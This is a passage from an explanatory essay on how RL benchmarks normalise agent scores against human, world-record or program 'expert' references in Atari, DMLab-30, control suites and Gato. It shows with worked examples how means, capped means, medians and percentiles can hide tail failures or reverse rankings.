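These results look much worse than those of Tsividis and colleagues, whose beginners mostly caught up with the tester, but those beginners were judged on their best scores rather than their averages. The newer players also played through a web browser, with the game running on a remote server, and any delay would have lowered their scores in fast games. The samples are small, with as few as eight people per game, and the 95% confidence interval for Frostbite runs from 167 to 2,834. The true figure for beginners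 could be well above or below 14%, but the tester was clearly not a typical beginner.

Other recent benchmarks collect human scores on new games instead of reusing the Atari scores. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) reports a human baseline from five people, who received only a short description of each game. They averaged 0.10 on the easy version of its Breakout task, with a spread of ±0.90, so one more player could have changed the baseline considerably.

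*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how language-model agents learn unfamiliar games, used 21 to 30 paid college students per game, with bonuses for the highest scores. Its human reference comes from the top one, three or five players, ranked by their highest score. Like a world record, the best score among 25 students reflects the luckiest or most talented player, and it would probably rise if the researchers recruited 100. However, the benchmark documents how many people played and how the reference players were chosen, which the standard Atari table does not.

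Papers still report inconsistent human scores for Atari. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists "average human" scores that match the human-starts figures for Alien, Enduro and Private Eye but the no-op figures for Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby, so averages over that table combine two different tests.

### Which claim each reference supports

The table below normalizes three agent scores against four kinds of human player. Zhang and colleagues' *Atari-HEAD* paper lists these agent scores as among the best of the time. The lengths of play differ, so the table shows only how far the choice of person can move the result.

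| Reference set to 100% | Frostbite | Breakout | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners after 10–15 minutes | 728% | 9,185% | 867% |
| Usual human score | 223% | 2,121% | 90% |
| Experienced amateurs, game paused | 30% | 139% | 22% |
| World record in SABER | 2.1% | 71% | 2.1% |

An agent that scores above 100% on the first row plays better than people who have just picked up the game. This is a modest claim, but it is the right one for testing whether a program can do what an ordinary person learns in half an hour. The comparison needs enough beginners to give a stable average, and equipment that doesn't hold them back.

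An agent that scores above 100% against the usual human score has, at best, beaten one professional's average in short episodes. That is a narrower claim than the name "human score" suggests, and even it is uncertain where the later table changed the score.

Comparing an agent with experienced players who can pause the game helps separate good decisions from fast reactions. The Breakout agent scores 139% against players who had unlimited time for each move, so quick reflexes alone can't explain its lead. In Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, the same comparison shows a large gap in play that doesn't appear at all against the beginner reference.

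World records are the best baseline for testing claims that an agent is "superhuman". If an agent's average beats the highest score any person has achieved in the same version of a game, the claim is strong, because comparing an average with a best score favours the human. The agent's advantage may still be stamina, as in Atlantis, where it never stops playing. Falling short of a record is much weaker evidence against the claim, since the record holder's own average would usually fall short too.

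## Who the expert is in DMLab-30 and the control suites

The Atari record has gaps, but it does describe the human player, a professional tester who had about two hours of practice per game. The standard human scores for DMLab-30 come with no description of the people who produced them. In the control suites, the score that defines 100% usually comes from a program.

### The DMLab-30 human scores

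An appendix to *IMPALA* lists a human score and a random score for each of the 30 tasks. Here are seven of them, with the results of the paper's strongest agent, a single network that plays all 30:

| Task | Human | Random | Agent | Agent, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select described object | 389.5 | −0.1 | 593.1 | 152% |
| Goal locations, large maze | 194.5 | 3.1 | 125.3 | 64% |
| Water maze | 54.0 | 4.1 | 31.1 | 54% |
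| Laser tag, three opponents, small map | 31.5 | −0.1 | 11.3 | 36% |
| Irreversible path, hard | 100.0 | 0.1 | 30.0 | 30% |
| Visuomotor mapping | 58.8 | 0.2 | 14.3 | 24% |
| Exploit deferred effects | 85.7 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 3% |

The agent's scores are averages over 500 episodes per task. The paper gives the human scores without stating who played, how many people took part, how long they practised or how many episodes they completed. It also doesn't describe what they saw or what controls they used. The agent received an image 96 pixels wide and 72 high and chose among nine fixed actions, each held for four frames. A person with a full-size screen and a mouse would probably find it much easier to aim in laser tag.

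*Scalable agent architecture for distributed training* (Soyer, Purves and Espeholt, 2018), the announcement that accompanied the suite, describes the tasks and the agent but never mentions human players. The axis of its results chart is labelled "Mean Capped Normalised Score", without the word "human". DeepMind's short guide to the levels in DeepMind Lab, the software behind the suite, has no human scores either, though it is a general page about settings such as episode length.

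The only hint of who the expert is comes from a personal website, where Santilli, in *deepmind lab*, captions videos of several DMLab-30 tasks as human player tests by DeepMind from 2018. If the captions are right, DeepMind recorded people playing these tasks, but they don't identify the players or connect the videos to the published scores.

The human player's practice alone could change the results a lot. In the large goal-finding maze, the agent gets 64% of the human score. If that player had practiced for hours, and a newcomer would score half as much, the agent would get about 130% of the newcomer's score.

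The human scores also affected training. DeepMind trained 24 copies of the strongest agent in parallel, with different settings. Periodically, the training software compared one copy's average human-normalized score with that of another copy chosen at random. If the other copy was more than five percentage points ahead, the software replaced the first copy's weights and settings with the other's. When the human score for a task is too high, progress on that task counts for too little in deciding which weights and settings are kept. Recalculating the percentages later with better human scores would not fully undo the error, because training with those scores might have produced a different agent.

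### One observer in Psychlab

DeepMind did describe its human testing for a related project from the same year. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) is a virtual psychology laboratory built inside DeepMind Lab. The player faces a simulated monitor and answers by looking at the correct part of it, which people do with a mouse.

All the human results came from one "expert observer", who was also one of the paper's authors. The observer sat about 30 centimetres from a 24-inch monitor, with the game in full-screen mode. Each episode lasted three minutes, and the tests became easier or harder depending on the answers.

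Results from one person who knows what the researchers hope to find are a weak basis for claims about people in general. There is some evidence that this observer was typical, at least in visual search. The observer found a target of a different colour equally fast among few or many items, but took longer with more items when only a combination of features set the target apart. Psychologists have seen this pattern in many earlier experiments. The DMLab-30 scores can't be checked this way because there are no earlier results to compare them with.

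Psychlab also shows why the missing details about the screen matter. The observer took the vision tests at 640 by 640 pixels and again at 84 by 84, the resolution used by the agent under test, UNREAL. The observer detected faint contrasts better at the higher resolution. Even at the lower one, the observer could recognize smaller shapes than UNREAL could, so resolution alone does not explain the agent's weaker acuity. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the game window also grew with the resolution, so some of the advantage at 640 by 640 may come from the larger picture.

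Leibo and colleagues also point out that people in a typical psychology experiment hear the instructions and finish within about an hour, while an agent has to work out the task from rewards over a very long training period. They compare the agent's training to that of monkeys in experiments, which can train for months and may develop skills that a person wouldn't develop in an hour.

Four of the DMLab-30 tasks are Psychlab tasks. *IMPALA* cites Psychlab as the origin of the tasks but not of their human scores, so we can't assume that the same author set those scores. In Psychlab's experiments, each correct answer was worth one point. If the visuomotor task in DMLab-30 works the same way, its human score of 58.8 must be an average over at least four episodes, because fewer whole-number scores can't average 58.8. One person could have played all of those episodes, or four people could have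 played one each.

Psychlab offers an alternative to percentages of a reference score. It reports the hardest level a player can handle, such as the smallest shape whose orientation the player can still recognize. Someone who needs a program to read small signs can use that result without knowing how well any expert did. The method only works for tasks with a meaningful scale of difficulty, which a foraging game or a laser-tag match may not have.

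### Programs called experts

The *IMPALA* appendix has another column, headed "Experts", for 30 programs that are experts only in the sense that each was trained on a single task. They average 44.5% of human level, with scores above 100% capped at 100%, while the agent that plays all 30 tasks reaches 49.4%. The multi-task agent beats the single-task program on 19 tasks, loses on eight and ties on three.

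*IMPALA* uses people, not these programs, as its 100% mark. Putting the programs there instead shows what can go wrong with a weak expert:

| Task | Random | Single-task program | Multi-task agent | Agent as % of human | Agent as % of single-task program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, fixed large map | 2.2 | 34.7 | 12.2 | 29% | 31% |
| Select non-matching object | 0.3 | 7.3 | 26.1 | 39% | 369% |
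| Laser tag, three opponents, large map | −0.2 | −0.1 | 4.1 | 23% | 4,300% |
| Laser tag, one opponent, large map | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 4% | undefined |
| Visual search | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1% | 100% |
| Execute random instruction | −5.9 | −49.9 | 66.8 | 28% | −165% |

In the foraging task, the single-task program is nearly as good as the human, so it hardly matters which one serves as the expert. In visual search, neither the agent nor the single-task program gets anything right, so the agent matches its "expert". In the instruction task, the single-task program does worse than random play, which reverses the scale, as in the Video Pinball figures. The 4,300% in laser tag is almost meaningless too, because the expert's lead over random play is the smallest difference the table's rounding can show.

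A single average over 30 tasks would not reveal such programs, which nobody would knowingly choose as experts. A moderately weak expert, like the one in the object-selection task, produces percentages that look like real success.

The same thing happens in Atari, where *IMPALA* also trained one program per game. In Freeway, the single-game program scored 0, the same as random play. The multi-game agent scored 21.4, or 72% of the usual human score, but its expert-normalized score is undefined because the single-game expert did no better than random play.

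### Control suites without people

The DeepMind Control Suite, released in 2018, gives agents a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so the total can't exceed 1,000. Researchers can average these totals across tasks without an expert score, since every task has the same range.

However, tasks with the same score range are not equally hard. When a pendulum starts out hanging down, the program earns nothing until it has swung the pendulum up, so even perfect control scores below 1,000. In another task, where the body already stands in the right place, the program may earn nearly the full amount. A score of 800 could therefore be close to perfect in one task and mediocre in another.

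*D4RL*, a collection of tests for learning from recorded data, does use experts. It sets 0% at the average score of random actions over 100 episodes. For Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, it sets 100% at the score of a program trained with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method. For the simulated hand, the expert is a program that first imitated human demonstrations and then improved by trial and error. In some mazes, 100% is the score of the hand-designed controller that collected the data, and in others it is an estimate of the highest possible score. An average across the collection therefore mixes percentages measured against four different kinds of reference.

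Program experts have advantages over human experts because developers can publish their code and settings, run them for thousands of episodes and report how much their scores vary. As in Atari, even a weak expert is enough to compare two new methods on the same fixed scale. But problems arise when readers take 100% to mean mastery, or when studies use different experts under the same name.

### The expert as one training run

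A program's score depends on how its developers trained it. *IMPALA* reports Atari results for two programs trained on Q*Bert with the same method and amount of play, but with neural networks of different depths. The shallow one scores 18,901 and the deep one 351,200. The multi-game agent scores 10,717, which is 56% of expert level if the shallow program is the expert, 3% if the deep one is, and 79% if the usual human score is used instead.

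Ordinary differences in how well the expert was trained also change the score. On *D4RL*'s scale for HalfCheetah, which runs from −280 to 12,135, a total reward of 9,000 is 75% of expert level. If the expert's training had gone slightly worse and ended at 10,000, the same reward would be 90%.

In their ANO paper, Zhang and colleagues took the TD3 expert scores for the six MuJoCo tasks from one earlier paper and most of the random scores from another. They set the random score for Swimmer to 0 because random play earns almost nothing there. If the two earlier papers used different versions of a task, the random score that sets 0% and the TD3 score that sets 100% would come from different tests.

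ANO's median score across the six tasks and all training runs is 101%, about level with the TD3 program that another team trained. The score doesn't measure how far either program is from the best possible movement. ANO trained for 10 million steps per task, and a TD3 program that trained for longer might have set a higher reference score.

The same experiments show how much a single setting can affect a trained program's score. Zhang and colleagues also tested PPO, a widely used training method, at two learning rates, which control how much the network changes at each update. Raising the rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut PPO's score from 92% of the TD3 expert's to 42%, measured by the average of the middle half of the results. If the higher-rate PPO were the expert, a program at 50% on the TD3 scale would score roughly 120%. A careful researcher would notice that this run had gone badly and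 not use it, but there is no agreed test for whether an expert has trained well enough.

### How Gato's expert score works

The best-known result on a scale whose expert is a program comes from Gato, a DeepMind network from 2022. With one set of weights, Gato can play Atari, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, of which 596 involve control and eight are collections of text and images.

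Gato did not learn the control tasks by trial and error. It learned to imitate recorded play, mostly by programs that specialized in a task or a group of similar tasks. The recordings also supplied the expert scores. For each task, DeepMind put the recorded episodes in order and took the average score over a window of consecutive episodes. It then moved the window along the whole recording and kept the highest average it found:

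**Expert score = max over j of (R_j + R_(j+1) + … + R_(j+W−1)) / W**

Here R_j is the total reward in episode j, and W is the number of episodes in the window. DeepMind set W to 1,000 episodes or a tenth of the recorded episodes, whichever was smaller. The result is the best performance the program sustained over a window, so one lucky episode has little effect. Where DeepMind used this score to filter Gato's training data, it kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of the score.

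The choice of window matters because many recordings cover a program's whole training, from its first attempts onwards. Suppose random play scores 0, and a program climbs to a steady 900, then falls to 700 by the end, averaging 600 overall. An imitator that scores 600 gets 67% when normalized by the best window, 86% by the final level and 100% by the overall average. DeepMind uses the best window, which is the strictest of the three and probably the most sensible, since the early attempts do not show what the program can do.

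An expert score taken from an agent's best window is still low if the agent is weak. For DeepMind Lab, the recordings came from a single IMPALA agent that had trained on 18 tasks. DeepMind then ran it on 255 tasks without further training and used the recordings from 254 of them to train Gato. The "expert" had therefore never practised at least 237 of the 255 tasks.

### What "over 450 of 604 tasks" means

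DeepMind's headline claim was that Gato performs over 450 of the 604 tasks at more than 50% of the expert score. To get this number, DeepMind ran Gato 50 times on each control task, averaged the results, rescaled each average so that random play was 0% and the expert was 100%, and counted the tasks above 50%.

The claim means that on about three quarters of the tasks, Gato's average score is more than halfway from the score of random play to that of the program it imitated. It does not mean that Gato succeeds at these tasks half of the time or is half as good as a person. The measure is a reasonable test of whether one network can absorb the skills of many specialists, which was the point of the project. But Gato had trained on all of these tasks, so the result is not evidence that it can handle new ones.

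A score of "50% of expert", halfway between random play and the expert, can be far above human level in one suite and far below it in another. *IMPALA*'s agents are a rough guide, although they are not the exact ones Gato imitated. In Breakout, the deep single-game agent scores 787, and 50% of expert is 1,364% of the usual human score. In the DMLab-30 water maze, with the multi-task agent as the expert, it is 27% of the human score.

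The 604 tasks are also much less varied than the number suggests. The 254 DeepMind Lab tasks make up 42% of the total, and Gato came close to its expert on more than 200 of them. Almost half of the headline count may therefore come from one family of three-dimensional games, nearly all of them with an expert that had not trained on the task. (How such counts behave in general is a separate problem.)

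### Gato's scores in later papers

*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) introduced JAT, another network that imitates specialist programs in many kinds of task. The paper divides JAT's results by the average expert score in JAT's training data, rather than by the expert's best window as Gato's paper did. An average is never higher than the best window of the same recording, so the same play would usually get a higher percentage on JAT's scale than on Gato's.

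The paper still compares the two agents, and it describes JAT as outperforming Gato on Atari, where their averages are 31.1% and 30.9%. A lead of 0.2 percentage points is too small to support that claim when the two agents have different experts and scoring rules. Gato leads by 87.0% to 62.8% on Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm handles objects, and that gap is harder to attribute to those differences. In BabyAI, a set of tasks about following written instructions, JAT has 39 tasks and Gato has 46, and JAT's developers could not identify the other seven.

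JAT's Atari results also show that a strong expert can make an agent look worse. On another summary measure in the same paper, apparently the average of the middle half of the games, JAT reaches 14.1% of expert level and 37.6% of human level. It beats the usual human score in 21 of 57 games. The expert programs score so far above the human tester that an agent can beat the tester and still have a low expert-normalized score.

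Gato's 87.0% on Meta-World is a percentage of the expert's reward, but *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) lists it as a "success rate", which is the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task. Meta-World gives partial reward for progress, such as moving the hand towards a drawer handle. An arm that always reaches the handle but never opens the drawer could therefore earn a sizeable share of the expert's reward with a success rate of zero. The normalized score doesn't show whether Gato's true success rate is higher or lower than 87%.

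The same paper compares its agent with the expert program that produced the agent's training examples for picking up objects in simulated homes. It reports that the tests used homes where the expert had not trained. This is fair to both, since each faces unfamiliar rooms, but the expert would probably do better in the homes it knows. As with Gato's DeepMind Lab expert, a score of 100% means matching a specialist outside its usual environments.

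### A person in one row and a program in the next

*RoboCat*, a 2023 paper on a DeepMind agent that controls robot arms, compares the agent with specialist programs on many tasks, but on a family of tasks called NIST-i it compares the agent with people who steered the arm by remote control. Both comparisons use success rates, so the results look alike even though the experts are very different.

The program experts in simulation also received the exact state of the scene, such as the positions of the objects, while RoboCat had to work from camera images. In every simulated family except tower building, RoboCat's performance was no more than 10% lower than theirs. Because the experts had more information, that is a better result than the same gap against another camera-based program would be. The human operators were handicapped because they had to move a robot arm remotely instead of using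 their own hands. Neither expert's score measures how well a person could do the task directly.

Zhang and colleagues keep their human and program scales separate and label them clearly. Their best version of ANO has a median of 81% in Atari and 101% in MuJoCo. The Atari figure depends mostly on how well the games tester played, and the MuJoCo figure on how well another team had trained TD3, so readers can't tell from the 20-point gap whether ANO is better at playing games or at moving simulated bodies.

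## What a mean of normalized scores measures

Once every game has a percentage, researchers usually want one number for the whole suite. The simplest is the mean, which is the sum of the percentages divided by the number of games. A game can count for far more than the others if the human barely beat random play in it, even though the mean seems to count every game equally.

### The weight hidden in the denominator

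For N games, the mean can be written like this:

**Mean = sum over games of (agent score − random score) / (N × (human score − random score))**

Each extra point in a game therefore adds 1 / (N × gap) to the mean, where N is the number of games and the gap is the human score minus the random-play score. These weights depend on how well one tester happened to do in each game, rather than on a deliberate choice.

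Double Dunk has one of the smallest gaps. In the scores from the *Nature* article, the tester averaged −15.5 and random play −18.6, so the gap is 3.1 points. Double DQN averaged −6.3:

(−6.3 − (−18.6)) / (−15.5 − (−18.6)) = 12.3 / 3.1 ≈ 397%

The score in Double Dunk is the player's points minus the opponent's. An agent that loses by six points a game gets a normalized score four times the human's. Its score is 559% when normalized with the later human score of −16.4.

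A small gap does the most damage when there is a lot of room above the human. Video Pinball has both. The tester scored 17,297.6 and random play 16,256.9, a gap of 1,040.7 points, while Double DQN scored 70,009. Here are some of the results published with Double DQN, for the original 49 games:

| Game | Human's lead over random play | DQN | Double DQN | Effect on Double DQN's lead in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
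| Video Pinball | 1,040.7 | 2,539% | 5,165% | +53.6 points |
| Double Dunk | 3.1 | 17% | 397% | +7.7 points |
| Boxing | 4.2 | 1,708% | 1,943% | +4.8 points |
| Breakout | 30.1 | 1,327% | 1,240% | −1.8 points |
| Private Eye | 69,546.4 | 2.5% | 0.9% | −0.03 points |
| **Mean of all 49** | | **241%** | **330%** | **+89 points** |

Video Pinball accounts for 60% of Double DQN's lead. Without it, DQN's mean is 193% and Double DQN's is 230%, which cuts the lead from 89 points to 36. Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout together make up about half of each program's mean.

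SABER lists a world record of 101,800 for Private Eye, or 146% on this scale. Matching that record would add only 3 points to an agent's 49-game mean, whereas Double DQN gets 105 points of its mean from Video Pinball.

Newer agents show the same pattern. DreamerV3 beats the human score in only seven of the 26 Atari100K games and scores zero in Freeway, but its published mean is 125%, where 100% is human level. More than 60% of its total normalized score comes from four games (Boxing, Krull, Up and Down, and Crazy Climber).

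*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner et al., 2020) also noted that a few games dominate the mean when the games tester's score counts as 100%. It recommended using the world record instead and capping scores there.

Researchers still divide by the same gaps. Lu and colleagues use them to measure how much worse an agent plays when it learns entirely inside its own simulation of the game. In Pong, DreamerV3 falls from −5.5 to −20.9, a drop of 15.4 points, or 44 percentage points after normalization. The same drop in Boxing would be 128 percentage points. They at least report each game separately, so a reader can spot an outlier.

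### Small gaps magnify small errors

A small gap also makes the percentage sensitive to errors in the reference scores. If the tester had scored 5% more in Video Pinball, the gap would have been 1,906 points and Double DQN's result would have dropped from 5,165% to about 2,820%. If the tester had scored 6% less, the tester would have been almost level with random play and Double DQN's result would have been close to two million percent. In Private Eye, a 5% change in the tester's score changes an agent's percentage by only about 5%.

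Errors of this size are quite possible because the reference is an average over about 20 episodes. Published reference scores already differ by more. The gap in Video Pinball is 1,041 points in the *Nature* figures, 1,411 in the later standard figures, and 1,947 in the figures behind the SABER comparison. Changing only this game's human score from the first set to the second would lower Double DQN's 49-game mean by 28 points.

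In the human-starts test, the gap in Video Pinball is negative, so the mean depends on whether researchers take the gap's absolute value. A tuned version of Double DQN has a mean of 475% across the 49 games with the absolute value and 180% with the ordinary formula. I would not put much faith in a summary that can change by 295 percentage points because of the sign of the gap in one game.

### How the reference can reverse a ranking

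The choice of human can change which agent is ahead, as well as the size of the lead. Suppose agents A and B play two games, with all scores measured as points above random play. A gets 20 in the first game and 100 in the second, while B gets 10 and 200.

| Reference scores | Agent A | Agent B | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 200 | (2.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 | (1.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.00 | A |
| 20 and 100 | (1.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.00 | (0.5 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.25 | B |

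Neither agent's play has changed. Each is twice as good as the other at one game, and the mean is higher for the agent whose better game has the lower reference score.

Fleming and Wallace (1986) described this problem in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, a paper on summarizing computer benchmarks. Engineers who benchmark computers time several programs on each machine and divide by the times of a reference machine. In a two-computer example from *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook section on the same subject, the mean makes whichever computer is the reference 5.05 times as fast as the other.

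Switching between the two published sets of human scores for Atari can reverse a ranking. On Boxing and Breakout alone, Double DQN's mean normalized score is higher than DQN's, 1,592% to 1,518%, with the tester's scores from the *Nature* article. With the later scores, DQN leads by 992% to 988%, mainly because the human score in Boxing rose from 4.3 to 12.1, which shrank Double DQN's normalized advantage in that game to about a third of its earlier size. These two games are hand-picked, and the second lead is tiny. Over all 49 games, Double DQN is ahead with either set.

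If everyone used the same reference scores, rankings would be consistent across papers, but they would still depend on which games the reference human was bad at.

### Why the geometric mean does not rescue Atari scores

Fleming and Wallace's remedy was the geometric mean: multiply the N normalized scores together and take the Nth root. In the example above, both agents get exactly 1 with either reference, so they tie. This works because the reference cancels out when one agent's result is divided by the other's:

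**Geometric mean of A / geometric mean of B = Nth root of the product of (A's score / B's score) over all games**

All scores here are still measured above random play, so changing the random baseline affects how two agents compare, but changing the human score no longer does.

Unlike computer running times, normalized game scores can be zero or negative, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. DQN and Double DQN both score 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, so each has a geometric mean of 0 over the 49 games, however well it plays the other 48. Negative scores are worse, because two results of −100% multiply to the same number as two results of +100%. An agent could do far worse than random play in two games and get the same product as one that matched the human in both.

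Replacing zeros with a small positive number avoids the zero product, but the result then depends on which number is used. If one of the 49 games is at zero, replacing it with 1% instead of 0.01% raises the geometric mean by about 10%. An improvement from 0.1% to 0.2% also raises the geometric mean as much as one from 100% to 200%, which is hard to defend when the first may be only a few lucky points.

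An older objection from computer benchmarking is that the geometric mean is not proportional to the time any machine takes to do a job. Engineers who care about total running time can add up the times instead. Atari scores can't be added this way because points in Pong and Video Pinball aren't comparable, so someone has to decide how much each game should count.

### Capping each score at 100%

DMLab-30 papers use a different remedy, the cap at 100% mentioned earlier. The *capped mean* is:

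**Capped mean = (1 / N) × sum over tasks of min(1, (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score))**

According to *IMPALA*, capping each task's normalized score at human level before averaging emphasizes solving many tasks over becoming superhuman at one. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the goal as human-level competence across the entire suite.

For the strongest agent in *IMPALA*, the cap cuts the 152% on selecting a described object to 100%. In laser tag against one opponent on the large map, the agent scored 0.3, where the human scored 12.7 and random play −0.2:

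(0.3 − (−0.2)) / (12.7 − (−0.2)) = 0.5 / 12.9 ≈ 4%

The cap lowers the average of the two tasks from 78% to 52%. It affects only two other tasks, both also about language, and lowers the agent's mean over the full suite from about 53% to 49.4%.

The effect on Atari is much larger. Capping the 49 scores gives DQN a mean of 72% and Double DQN 77%, so Double DQN's lead shrinks from 89 points to less than 5. Video Pinball now contributes no more than any other game at human level. But the capped mean ignores all progress beyond the human score, including real progress in games where the tester was weak.

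Capping each game's score at the world record leaves more room for improvement. DreamerV3 averages 74% of the record over 57 games without a cap and 38% with one. Nearly all of the difference comes from five games in which it scored three to seven times the record.

Capped scores still depend on the reference. In the two-game example, capping reverses both rankings. With references of 10 and 200, A drops to 0.75 and B stays at 1.00, so B now wins. With references of 20 and 100, A now wins. A human score that is too low also gives an agent full marks before it reaches human level, which is a concern in DMLab-30, where the human players are undocumented.

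### Failures that survive the cap

The cap stops a superhuman score from making up for a failure elsewhere, but ordinary good scores still can. In a suite of 30 tasks, scoring zero on one lowers the capped mean by at most 3.3 points, so an agent could do that and still average 96.7%.

The results published with DreamerV3 include a failure of this kind by R2D2+, an agent that learns from stored experience and was trained for 10 billion steps. Its capped mean on DMLab-30 is 85.4%, and it matches or beats the human score on half of the tasks. But it scored 0.0 in laser tag against one opponent on the large map, where the human scored 12.7.

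The same results follow an IMPALA agent through its training:

| Agent | Training steps | Capped mean | Laser tag, one opponent, large map | Laser tag, one opponent, small map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 100 million | 31.0% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| IMPALA | 1 billion | 66.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IMPALA | 10 billion | 85.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R2D2+ | 10 billion | 85.4% | 0.0 | 31.8 |
| Human | | 100% | 12.7 | 18.6 |

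IMPALA's capped mean nearly tripled while its play in both laser-tag tasks stayed close to random. Someone who saw only the average would reasonably and correctly assume that the agent was getting better at most things, but couldn't tell that it had learned almost nothing about fighting a single opponent.

The mean scores of the last two agents are only 0.3 points apart, but R2D2+ comfortably beats the human on the small map, where IMPALA scores nothing. IMPALA makes up the difference on other tasks, such as the one about deferred effects, where it gets 70% of the human score and R2D2+ gets 38%. Letting strong results on some tasks offset weak results on others may be acceptable for comparing general learning methods, but it matters a great deal to anyone who needs to know whether an agent can win at laser tag.

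A capped mean rules out such failures only when it is very close to 100%. With 30 tasks, it must be above 96.7% to guarantee that no task is at zero, and above 98.3% to guarantee that every task is over 50%. At 85.4%, up to four tasks could be at zero.

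## What medians, trimmed means and threshold counts leave out

Researchers who distrust the mean usually switch to a statistic that one enormous score can't distort, or count the games in which an agent beats the human. These summaries are less helpful for finding *tail failures*, which are very low scores on a few tasks that the headline number doesn't show.

### Three agents on twenty tasks

*Agent57*, a 2020 DeepMind blog post by Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, compares two imaginary agents on 20 tasks. Agent A gets 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on eight. Agent B gets 150% on all 20. A has the higher mean and median, but B is clearly the better all-round player, because A does no better than random play on 40% of the tasks.

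A third imaginary agent, C, is a harder case. It gets 150% on 19 tasks and 0% on one.

| Statistic | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 240% | 150% | 142.5% |
| Median | 200% | 150% | 150% |
| Interquartile mean | 230% | 150% | 150% |
| Capped mean | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| Tasks above 100% | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| 5th percentile (interpolated) | 0% | 150% | 142.5% |
| Minimum | 0% | 150% | 0% |

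The *median* is the middle score when the scores are in order. With 20 tasks, it is the average of the 10th and 11th scores, which are both 200% for agent A. An agent's nine lowest scores could all fall to zero without changing the median.

The *interquartile mean* (IQM) is a trimmed mean. It drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. For agent A, that leaves three scores of 0%, four of 200% and three of 500%:

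(3 × 0% + 4 × 200% + 3 × 500%) / 10 = 230%

The IQM drops five of A's eight zeros and five of its eight scores of 500%. It also drops C's only zero, which is among C's five lowest scores, so C's IQM is the same as B's.

A *threshold count* is the number or fraction of tasks on which a score passes a set level, here 100%. Like the capped mean, it ranks B above A. The two statistics give identical figures here only because no agent scores between 0% and 100% on any task. Both show that C falls short, but not in what way. A capped mean of 95% could also come from an agent that scores 95% on every task, and 19 passes out of 20 could mean that the remaining task was a near miss.

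The *5th percentile* is the score that 5% of the results fall below. Puigdomènech and colleagues recommend it as a measure of generality because it describes the hardest games. With 20 tasks, however, 5% is one task, so the percentile falls between the lowest and second-lowest scores, and its value depends on how it is calculated. A common method of interpolation goes 95% of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest, which gives C a score of 142.5%. A simpler method takes the lowest score, which gives C 0%. If C failed one task out of 100, neither method would show the failure.

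The minimum is the only statistic in the table that shows C scored zero on one of its tasks. But it depends on a single score, so an agent that failed all 20 tasks would have the same minimum. Readers need the other scores to tell the two agents apart.

### A human-level median

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one network to play all 57 Atari games. PopArt rescales the learning signal from each game so that the games with the largest rewards don't dominate training. The agent's median human-normalized score was 110.7%, and the abstract describes the agent as the first to surpass human-level performance on this set of games as a single agent.

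With 57 games, the median is the 29th score. A median of 110.7% therefore means the agent scored at least 110.7% in 29 games. In the other 28, it could have been just behind the human or no better than random play. The paper shows the results for individual games only as bars on a logarithmic scale, which cannot show a score of zero.

The abstract also says that the agent "exceeds median human performance", which is easy to misread. The median is over games, not over people.

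The margin was also small. Hessel and colleagues tested the agent with no-op starts and human starts. They also trained a second version on the games' real rewards, without the usual clipping of each reward to between −1 and +1:

| Training rewards | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 110.7% | 101.5% |
| Unclipped | 107.0% | 93.7% |

One of the four medians is below human level. The median of 57 scores is the score in a single game, so a different result in one game near the middle could move the median from one side of 100% to the other.

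A median near zero proves widespread failure, so it is more informative than a median above 100%, which still allows failure in nearly half of the games. The older IMPALA agent, trained on unclipped rewards, had a median of 0.3% with no-op starts, and Hessel and colleagues correctly conclude that it learned nothing in at least half of the games.

### The bottom of the Agent57 table

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports several statistics side by side. The table below compares Agent57 with three other agents: NGU, its direct predecessor; R2D2 (bandit), an improved version of an earlier DeepMind agent; and MuZero, which plans using a learned model of the game.

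| Statistic | Agent57 | R2D2 (bandit) | NGU | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 3,422% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 1,360% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 96.9% | 95.1% | 89.9% |
| Games above human | 57 | 54 | 51 | 51 |
| 10th percentile | 184% | 117% | 108% | 76% |
| 5th percentile | 116.67% | 93.25% | 64.10% | 0.03% |

MuZero has the highest mean and median and the lowest capped mean. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture. Someone choosing an agent by its median would pick MuZero, even though its 5th-percentile score is almost exactly that of random play.

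The table also shows a weakness of threshold counts. NGU and MuZero both beat the human in 51 games and fell short in six, but the capped means reveal how differently they failed. Each of the 51 successes adds 100% to the total before averaging, so whatever is left must come from the other six games:

NGU: (57 × 95.07% − 51 × 100%) / 6 ≈ 53%

MuZero: (57 × 89.92% − 51 × 100%) / 6 ≈ 4%

NGU and MuZero each beat the human score in 51 of 57 games, so they have the same threshold count. In the six games each lost, NGU on average got about halfway from random play to the human score, while MuZero got almost nowhere.

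The 5th percentile has a blind spot too. With 57 games, the usual interpolation falls between the third-lowest and fourth-lowest scores, so the lowest two have no effect. Skiing shows that this matters even for Agent57. The best possible score in Skiing is −3,272, which is only 108% of human level:

(−3,272 − (−17,098.1)) / (−4,336.9 − (−17,098.1)) ≈ 108%

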